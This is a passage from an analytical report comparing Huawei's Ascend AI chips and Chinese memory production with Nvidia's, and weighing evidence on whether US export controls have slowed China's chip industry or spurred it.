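Analysts disagree about how far Chinese memory lags. Epoch AI puts it two generations behind the leaders. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts it one behind, because CXMT is shipping an equivalent of HBM3E in 2026 and SK Hynix, the market leader, shipped that generation in volume in 2024. But CXMT has only begun small-scale production of HBM3E, which will matter little until the company can make enough of it.

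Huawei has avoided part of the problem by designing the 950PR to use slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. The chip has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth. Smuggling in more HBM would also help, but even ten times the domestic supply in 2028, worth more than $40 billion, would bring Huawei to only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

### From too little memory to too little speed

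Epoch AI splits the gap into how much usable HBM each company gets and how much computing speed it pairs with each gigabyte. The table compares Nvidia with only the part of Huawei's production that uses Chinese-made HBM, so the gap it shows is larger than the overall gap of 26 times.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing speed per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
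| Total computing speed | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

By 2028, Huawei would have far more memory but would still produce only about 1% as much computing speed as Nvidia, roughly 1 million H100-equivalents against nearly 100 million. Nvidia plans to put much more logic beside each gigabyte of memory, partly because it is also short of memory. Its upcoming Rubin Ultra was originally going to have 1 TB, but recent reports mention versions with as little as 192 GB.

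Huawei, however, plans to increase memory faster than computing speed. The 960DT, due in early 2027, is twice as fast as the 950DT but has 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT. If HBM limits production, the same supply would yield a third less total computing speed with the 960DT than with that version. The higher ratio of memory to speed would suit answering users' questions better than training new models.

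Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, less than a fifth of Nvidia's estimated output in 2028. The new roadmap Huawei announced in September hardly changes this result at FP8. Epoch AI had assumed the Ascend 980 would reach 16,000 TFLOPS at FP4, which implies about 8,000 at FP8, and Huawei now gives 7,200.

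### Connecting more chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs over optical links, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. SemiAnalysis calculated that the Huawei system has almost twice the total computing speed of the NVL72, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, 2025) describes the software that Huawei's cloud business uses to serve DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and other models on the system.

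Huawei's customers pay nearly twice as much as Nvidia's and use about 2.4 times as much power for the same peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives about $8 million and nearly 600 kW for Huawei's CloudMatrix, against $2.6 million and a quarter of the power for Nvidia's NVL72. The CloudMatrix has a peak speed of 300,000 TFLOPS, compared with about 180,000 for the NVL72.

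Size also makes communication harder. In an NVL72, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, 0.9 TB/s for Blackwell, even when all of them are sending at once. A CloudMatrix can do the same at 0.4 TB/s. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips at 1 TB/s each, but they can't all communicate with one another at full speed. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, and data travelling between distant chips shares links with other traffic. The 1 TB/s is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network, and Huawei has not published how much the network can carry when all the chips are sending at once.

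Some work fits this arrangement well, such as running mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. When the experts are spread over many chips, each chip holds and runs fewer of them, and the messages between chips are tiny. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to say that these systems make up for Huawei's weaker chips.

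### What DeepSeek measured

The best public evidence on how Ascend chips perform in use comes from DeepSeek, which published figures on 1 December 2026 from chips serving its V4.1 Flash model to the public. A model answers a prompt in two steps. It first reads the whole prompt (prefill), which takes mostly arithmetic, and then writes the answer (decoding), which takes mostly memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at decoding.

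When DeepSeek ran Huawei's Ascend 950DT on prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, compared with 205 on a competing chip DeepSeek did not name, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, an Ascend earned 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour, about 37% of what the competing chip earned. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the competitor as a Blackwell-class Nvidia chip.

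One Blackwell does the work of about 2.7 Ascend 950DTs, far fewer than the 6.75 that peak FP4 speeds suggest, because the 950DT lags less in memory bandwidth. It has about 17% of Blackwell's peak FP8 speed but half its memory bandwidth, and its performance, at about 37% of Blackwell's, falls between the two. This is also a smaller gap than DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had expected. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which he reportedly treated 16,000 Huawei chips as equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's, a ratio of four to one.

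If each Ascend chip earned 37% as much as an Nvidia chip, Huawei's 2026 output would be worth about 9% of Nvidia's (1.5 × 0.37 ÷ 5.9), more than double its share of peak computing speed. That is an upper limit, because half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which have much less bandwidth, and part of Nvidia's output is Rubin, which is faster than Blackwell. The measurement also covers only one model, which DeepSeek adapted to Huawei's hardware.

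DeepSeek didn't disclose what it paid for chips or electricity, so the revenue figures don't show which platform is cheaper. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the Ascend would earn about three-quarters as much as the B300 per dollar spent on the chip, which is close enough for cheap buildings and electricity to matter.

### Software

Part of the gap between peak and useful speed comes from software. Nearly every AI developer knows CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind it. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A Huawei researcher complained that CANN made the chips difficult and unstable to use, according to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open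 source AI tools*.

Software can greatly change the results from identical chips. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which switching the program that serves models raised an Nvidia rack's output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second per chip. According to TecnoAndroid, DeepSeek achieved a 2.75-fold gain on the 950DT by using new low-level code and spreading the model's experts over 64 cards instead of 32.

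DeepSeek has published much of that code. In September it released Ascend versions of its libraries for matrix multiplication and for communication between chips, keeping the programming interfaces of the Nvidia versions so that developers would have less to rewrite. Few developers have switched so far. TechRadar counted 515 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, for the Ascend matrix library and 8,522 for the Nvidia one. The Ascend libraries also require Ascend 950-series chips, which are scarce.

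Training remains the harder task for Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, Huawei says DeepSeek used Ascends for part of the training of V4-Flash, a smaller model in its V4 series. Reuters' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reported that Huawei expects customers to use its systems widely for training in 2027. As more Chinese labs work on Ascends, they will find and fix more faults, so the software gap could close sooner than the manufacturing gap.

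### Horinger and Colossus 2

One of Huawei's largest data centres is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing power at 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei hasn't published the site's computing power, so Epoch AI used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment on the roofs. From this it estimated how much heat the equipment could remove, and so how much power the computers use. It roughly checked the power estimate against the site's electrical substation and backup generators. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate the mix of chips, at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

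| | Horinger, August 2026 | Colossus 2, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power used by the computers | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 476 | 1,175 |

The figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026). Colossus 2 uses 5.6 times as much power as the Horinger site and gets 2.5 times as much computing speed from each megawatt, which together account for the gap of nearly 14 times. Xataka reports that SemiAnalysis also found Nvidia's recent chips to be about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. With the same power, a site full of Ascends would have 40% of the computing speed of a site full of Nvidia chips.

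Horinger is growing more slowly than its rivals. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building for Ascend 950s opens. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, the largest site would have about 6.6 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, and Horinger would fall from 7% of the largest site's computing power to about 2%.

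Cheap electricity would do little to make up for the inefficient chips. Power in Ulanqab, another data-centre hub in Inner Mongolia, costs 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the industrial price in Beijing, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). At that price, Horinger's computers would use about $80 million of electricity a year (170,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.358 yuan). Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion to build and equip, so even free electricity would save little by comparison.

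The amount of electrical power matters more than its price, and China can add it quickly. Envision, a Chinese wind-turbine maker, built the first 120 MW of a campus in Ulanqab in under a year at about a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects, according to *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* in Tom's Hardware. China has about 24 GW of data-centre capacity, compared with 56 GW in the United States, and companies have announced or begun another 50 GW. Heffernan concludes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that energy will decide the contest.

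His own numbers suggest that China is short of chips rather than power. He estimates that all the Ascends made since 2025 can use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2026. At Horinger's figure of about 1.5 kW per chip, including the rest of the server, a year's production of 1.5 million Ascends would similarly need only 2.3 GW. Power would begin to matter if American companies ran short of it while China had enough chips to fill its data centres. Even then, 74 GW of Ascends at today's efficiency would do the work of about 30 GW of Nvidia chips.

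### Two roadmaps

Huawei presented new plans for its AI chips in September 2026, after Epoch AI made its forecast. Huawei's figures in the table come from the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, and Nvidia's come from Epoch AI. The Rubin Ultra figures are estimates.

| Chip | Expected | Speed at FP4 (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
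|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13,500 | 8 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 35,000 | 22 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 4,000 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | autumn 2027 | 8,000 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 14,000 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | about 38,000 | about 31 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 28,000 | 38.4 |

Epoch AI expected the gap per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027, based on the speeds of Rubin and the Ascend 950. Huawei has since moved the 960DT's release forward by three quarters, so a fairer figure for early 2027 is about 9 times, falling to 4.4 times when the 960PR arrives. The gap in years hardly changes. The Ascend 970 would match the B300's FP4 speed three years after the B300's release, and the Ascend 980 would still be slower than a Rubin chip from 2026.

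Huawei has to get most of these gains without denser transistors. The 960 uses N+3, like the 950, and the 970 will probably use N+4, which is only about 20% denser. The rest must come from larger dies, more dies in each package, and circuits that favour FP4. Each of these makes packages harder to assemble and failures more expensive. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company can't yet meet demand in China and has no plans for a full expansion abroad.

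He writes that the first Ascend with LogicFolding will be the 990, around 2030, after all of these. Nvidia's Feynman, the generation after Rubin, should begin shipping in 2028 and will reportedly stack logic made on TSMC's A16, a 1.6 nm-class process.

### A method both sides can use

If stacking doubled the speed of every Ascend chip Huawei makes in 2026 without reducing the number made, Huawei's output of computing power would rise from under 4% of Nvidia's to under 8%. If Nvidia did the same with its chips, the figure would fall back to under 4%.

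The comparison of transistor densities works the same way:

gap = (Nvidia's layers × density per layer) ÷ (Huawei's layers × density per layer)

When Nvidia and Huawei both use two layers, stacking gives neither an advantage, and only the difference in their manufacturing processes remains. If Nvidia stacks first, its advantage grows until Huawei catches up.

| Year | Nvidia (MTr/mm² of footprint) | Huawei (MTr/mm² of footprint) | Gap |
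|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Rubin, one layer of N3P: 224 | Ascend 950, one layer of N+3: 113 | 2.0 times |
| 2028 | Feynman, two layers of A16: over 500 | Ascend 970, one layer of N+4: about 137 | 3.7 times |
| 2030 | Feynman or a successor: over 500 | Ascend 990, two layers of N+4: about 275 | 1.8 times or more |

These are upper limits for both companies. Epoch AI assumed that both of Feynman's layers will use A16, but Nvidia could choose an older process for one of them, as AMD does. The 2030 figure for Huawei assumes that it folds the whole chip, but its first folded phone chip was 1.54 times as dense as the flat one, not twice. It also assumes that SMIC will have nothing better than N+4 by then.

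Huawei could in theory beat Feynman's density by using more layers. Four layers of N+4 would hold about 550 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. But an AI chip that already draws 1,000 W cannot handle more heat, so its performance depends on how much work it does per watt, and Huawei is about 2.5 times behind on that measure. Nvidia could also add layers, and its transistors would give off less heat for the same work.

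Stacking would help Huawei more if it relieved a shortage that is worse for Huawei than for Nvidia. Until about 2028 that shortage is HBM, and stacking logic doesn't produce any. Stacking ordinary DRAM directly on the logic, as Dongfang Suanxin has done with its DF1000, might ease the shortage. Huawei's 3D Folding plan also bonds memory to logic. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that CXMT uses only about 9% of its DRAM wafers for HBM in 2026, so a chip that could use the other 91% would have far more memory to draw on. But those wafers also supply phones and computers, and Nvidia's suppliers have longer-term plans to put memory on logic too.

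Epoch AI expects memory to be less scarce after 2028. Folding would then be more useful, because it increases computing speed per gigabyte of memory. Placing more dies side by side does the same without the added heat of folding, as long as the package has room.

Huawei could also gain if Nvidia slowed down. Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra racks have reportedly been delayed to 2028, and it depends on the same few memory makers as its competitors. If TSMC's chips stopped improving for several years while SMIC moved from N+3 to N+5 and Huawei learned to fold whole chips, the gap in computing power per chip could shrink to less than twofold. Huawei would still need to make several times as many chips as it does now, with memory that Chinese factories have yet to produce in volume.

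## Have the sanctions slowed China or pushed it to build its own industry?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will nearly double its output of AI chips in 2026 but still produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Supporters of export controls emphasize the gap with Nvidia, while opponents emphasize Huawei's growth and argue that Washington helped the company by taking its strongest competitor off the Chinese market. Both claims can be true, because a policy can speed up an industry's growth and still keep it small.

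### The case that the controls bind

Chris McGuire makes the fullest argument that the controls work in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, just after the Trump administration announced that it would allow H200 sales to China. In his account, SMIC is stuck near 7 nm because it can't buy better machines, and Huawei can't make up for weak chips by making more of them. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. He expects China's shortage to get worse because the computing power used to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

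McGuire spent a decade at the State Department and worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, so he is defending a policy his former colleagues wrote. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes the same side. He wrote in January 2026 that selling chips to China would boost its own chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Anthropic competes with the Chinese AI companies that would buy those chips.

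Evidence that the sanctions have slowed China carries more weight when it comes from Chinese sources, which have an interest in playing down the damage. Huawei's He Tingbo told China's People's Daily that external restrictions made the company hit the "wall" in chip scaling earlier than its peers, according to a Reuters report in Inside Retail. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article on Chinese progress in the state newspaper Global Times, the telecom expert Xiang Ligang still names the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck.

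### The case that they backfire

Jensen Huang has argued for years that the bans strengthen Nvidia's Chinese rivals. "All in all, the export control was a failure," he said in May 2025, according to Quartz, because it gave local companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster. He repeated the argument to Congress on 1 December 2026. Huang has a large financial stake in the debate. He has valued China's AI market at $50 billion and now puts Nvidia's share of it at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. According to the senior Democrat quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), he also conceded to lawmakers that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied.

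Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) gives a better reason to believe him by explaining why Beijing turns down chips that Chinese companies want. (Google, which also makes AI chips, is a donor to Brookings.) Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, then banned it in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Chinese officials apparently concluded that Washington could withdraw any American chip once their companies depended on it. By mid-May 2026, Washington had approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200, but no Chinese company had bought one.

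Beijing has accepted this kind of sacrifice before. In the early 2000s it refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic payments, though their networks were better than China UnionPay's. Mastercard didn't process its first domestic transaction until 2024, long after UnionPay had caught up. The precedent supports the argument that sanctions backfire, but it also weakens it a little, because Beijing protected UnionPay without American sanctions to provoke it.

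The controls have shifted spending to Chinese suppliers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes faster adoption of Chinese equipment and products as their "principal effect", and reports that the government has told companies to buy Chinese even when foreign products are better. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that in December 2026 Tencent was considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. That budget was at least 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion. Buyers can switch suppliers in weeks, but new factories take years to build, and the report's sources said that Chinese factories can't keep up with demand. They also expected Tencent's total spending to fall in 2027.

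### What is the time worth?

A third group accepts that China will eventually build what it needs and wants to use the years before then. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) attributes this view to Anthropic and many others who favour tight controls. They expect AI systems to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. They also argue that the United States can slow its own development for safety's sake only if China slows down too. The delay gains American companies little if they neither slow down nor pull further ahead. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) argues for putting the effort into advancing faster instead, because each new law strengthens China's commitment to making its own chips.

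Rhodium, which sells research on China to businesses, modelled the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. The figures below are its scenarios for 2030.

| American policy | Chinese chip production expands slowly | Chinese chip production expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese firms renting chips from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
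| Strict, with strong enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is completely right that strict controls make Chinese production expand quickly and looser ones slowly, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Before then, strict controls would give a larger lead, 12 times in 2027 compared with a peak of 7 times under looser ones. But they would also leave China with its own industry after 2030 and less reason to fear the next ban. If the controls have little influence on how hard China tries, strict ones give the United States a larger lead in every year of the model.

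### What would China have built without controls?

Without the sanctions, Huawei would almost certainly have better chips. It lost access to TSMC in 2020, and its flagship phone that year used TSMC's N5 process, which is about a fifth denser than the N+3 process in its 2025 flagship. By 2025, TSMC's other customers could buy chips twice as dense as N+3.

It is harder to say where SMIC would be without the sanctions. If TSMC had kept making Huawei's chips, SMIC would not have had its largest 7 nm customer, and a new process needs customers to pay for it. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker that was free to buy EUV machines, gave up on 7 nm in 2018 because it did not expect the business to be profitable. But SMIC could have bought EUV machines and called on American engineers, and would not have needed quadruple patterning to reach N+3's density.

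Much of the state money predates the sanctions too. China's national chip fund raised $22 billion in 2014, five years before Washington blacklisted Huawei, then $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024, according to Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?*. The second round was about a third larger than the first, and the third was nearly two-thirds larger than the second, so the sanctions probably added to an effort that was already large.

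Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, gives the sanctions more credit for pushing China to build its own industry. He asked an American journalist to pass on his thanks to Donald Trump, according to Digi24's *China, în cursa pentru independența tehnologică*, which summarises a New York Times analysis. The analysis treats the sanctions' effect as less certain, because China had been pursuing self-sufficiency under Xi Jinping for years. Ren also says he leads more than 2,000 companies working toward self-sufficiency of over 70% by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. China's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, had already aimed for about the same level of self-sufficiency in chips by 2025.

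The argument that sanctions backfire is therefore much stronger for chips than for chipmaking machines. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese designers customers they would otherwise have to compete for. A ban on EUV machines gives Chinese toolmakers potential customers too, but they have no EUV machine to sell and may not have one for a decade. ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, makes the same distinction in *Export controls chip away US AI leadership* (2025). It opposes sweeping bans on chip sales but wants to keep the allied controls on lithography.

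### Have lost sales hurt foreign suppliers?

Weeks before the October 2022 rules, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) warned that limits on older equipment would hurt American and perhaps other foreign firms without doing much damage to Chinese innovation. The actual rules were narrower than the article feared, and toolmakers benefited at first. China became ASML's biggest market as its factories stockpiled equipment. But some of those sales would otherwise have come in later years, and American toolmakers have already lost ground at the memory maker YMTC. The MATCH Act would be a much harder test of the warning, because it would cut off equipment that Chinese factories still buy in large quantities.

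Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire, and took a $5.5 billion write-off when Washington banned the H20. Epoch AI estimates its total shipments at 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and 5.9 million in 2026, so it still has money for research despite the lost Chinese sales. Nvidia faces a greater risk in the long run. Chinese developers who would have written for its software are learning Huawei's, and if Washington restricts sales to more countries, Brookings expects American companies to lose buyers there as well.

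### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

SMIC's first 7 nm-class chip came about three years after TSMC's, and its N+3 process came about five years after TSMC had passed the same density, so by this count the manufacturing lag has grown. But that first chip was only a Bitcoin miner. TSMC's process was five years old by the time SMIC had a full 7 nm phone processor on sale, so the lag has stayed the same if we count only phone processors. Ahmad and Wagner, whose firm sells teardowns and has customers on both sides of the argument, also conclude that China is advancing without closing the gap.

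China looks stronger when judged by market share. Huawei had a fifth of China's AI processor market in 2025, double its share two years earlier, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But a company's share also rises when its competitors have to leave, even if its chips are no better.

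### How have the forecasts done?

Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, told a House committee in September 2023 that she had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. That October, Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president who pioneered immersion lithography, told Bloomberg that SMIC should be able to reach 5 nm with machines it already had. The table lists these with other dated predictions.

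| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jones, 2022: SMIC could reach second-generation 7 nm or even 6 nm by 2023 | second generation in 2023, 6 nm-class in late 2025 |
| Raimondo, September 2023: no evidence of 7 nm "at scale" | an estimated 30,000–60,000 wafers a month |
| Lin, October 2023: 5 nm is possible with existing machines | best process is about 18% less dense than TSMC's N5 |
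| US Commerce Department, June 2025: China will make 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | about 800,000 from Huawei alone |
| McGuire, December 2025: Huawei will make 1–2 million AI chips in 2026, with at most 4% of Nvidia's computing power | about 1.5 million, with just under 4% |
| McGuire, December 2025: Beijing's refusal of American chips is a bargaining tactic | Beijing was still restricting the H200 in August 2026 |

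SMIC did better than the officials expected but took longer than the engineers thought it would. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips for 2025 was too low by a factor of four, but many of Huawei's chips that year contained TSMC dies and stockpiled Korean memory. The figure may have been close to what China could make entirely by itself.

McGuire's production forecast has held up well, though it looked only a year ahead. His mistake about Beijing matters more for policy. When he warned about three million H200s, he assumed that China would let its companies buy them. Brookings also predicted, in *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), that cutting off American chips would make China develop its own more effectively. That prediction was only half right, because Huawei's production did grow, but its Ascend 950 is slower on paper than the 910C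 it follows.

### Chip shortages and good models

Chinese AI developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in the paper on its V3.2 model. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has warned that his company's chip shortage could grow over the next two years. In November 2026, after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

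Executives have reasons to blame Washington for slow progress, and Tencent had just missed its revenue forecast. But admitting to a shortage also worries investors, and Tencent was specific about the effects. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports that its cloud business mostly runs finished models, for which a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips is enough. Training the next model will slow down. Lau added that the rule would probably speed up the development of Chinese chips, so his comments suggest that sanctions both slow China and push it to build its own industry.

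The best Chinese models have nevertheless trailed American ones by only about six months, according to the Hindustan Times. Defence24 takes this as proof that the controls failed, but it is weak evidence about Chinese chips because many of the models rely little on them. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their computing power from overseas data centres and another fifth from smuggled chips. The Chinese start-up Moonshot trains its Kimi models mainly on rented machines and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

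Some of the quality may also come from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says it has seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it links to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its results and credits changes to its model's architecture. If Moonshot is right, that is another reason not to judge chips by models, since a better-designed model needs less computing power. A benchmark score also doesn't show how many experiments a company could run or how many users it can serve.

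Some of these supports are now weakening. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November 2026, may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the usual six months between its major models could become a year or more if it lost all its overseas capacity, and that data centres in China could not make up the loss. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). If the lag does grow in 2027, sanctions may not be the only cause, because American companies are also cracking down on distillation. The most informative models will be those trained entirely on Ascends.

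### Stopped, slowed or limited?

People on both sides of the debate often use "the controls work" to mean different things. A control stops production if no Chinese factory can make a certain kind of chip. It slows production if the chip arrives years later than it otherwise would. It limits volume if the chip arrives on time but in small numbers.

The controls did not stop 7 nm-class production. SMIC was shipping such chips 15 months before the October 2022 rules and has improved the process twice since. But the controls have so far stopped China from making anything as dense as TSMC's N5. SMIC could reach that density with N+4, while a process like N3 or N2 is much further away.

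There is good evidence that the sanctions have slowed China, but nobody can say exactly how much without knowing what SMIC would have done with EUV machines and fewer customers. The loss is clearer for Huawei's own chips, which have lost about five years of progress in density.

The evidence that sanctions have slowed China is most direct for production volume. SMIC's 7 nm-class lines can't serve all the designers who want them, and only a fifth of the HBM3 memory that CXMT makes is usable, according to the Hindustan Times. The controls don't explain all of this, since a newcomer to HBM would have had poor yields anyway. But the newspaper attributes much of SMIC's slow expansion to its trouble getting advanced machines.

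A volume limit mostly hurts companies that need hundreds of thousands of chips, such as AI developers, and has little effect on buyers that need a few thousand, such as an army or a telephone network. Ahmad and Wagner similarly argue that Chinese chips can be strategically important in phones, networks and security work without matching TSMC's. The limit also loosens whenever a Chinese factory adds a working production line, and the EUV ban can delay new lines but can't prevent them.
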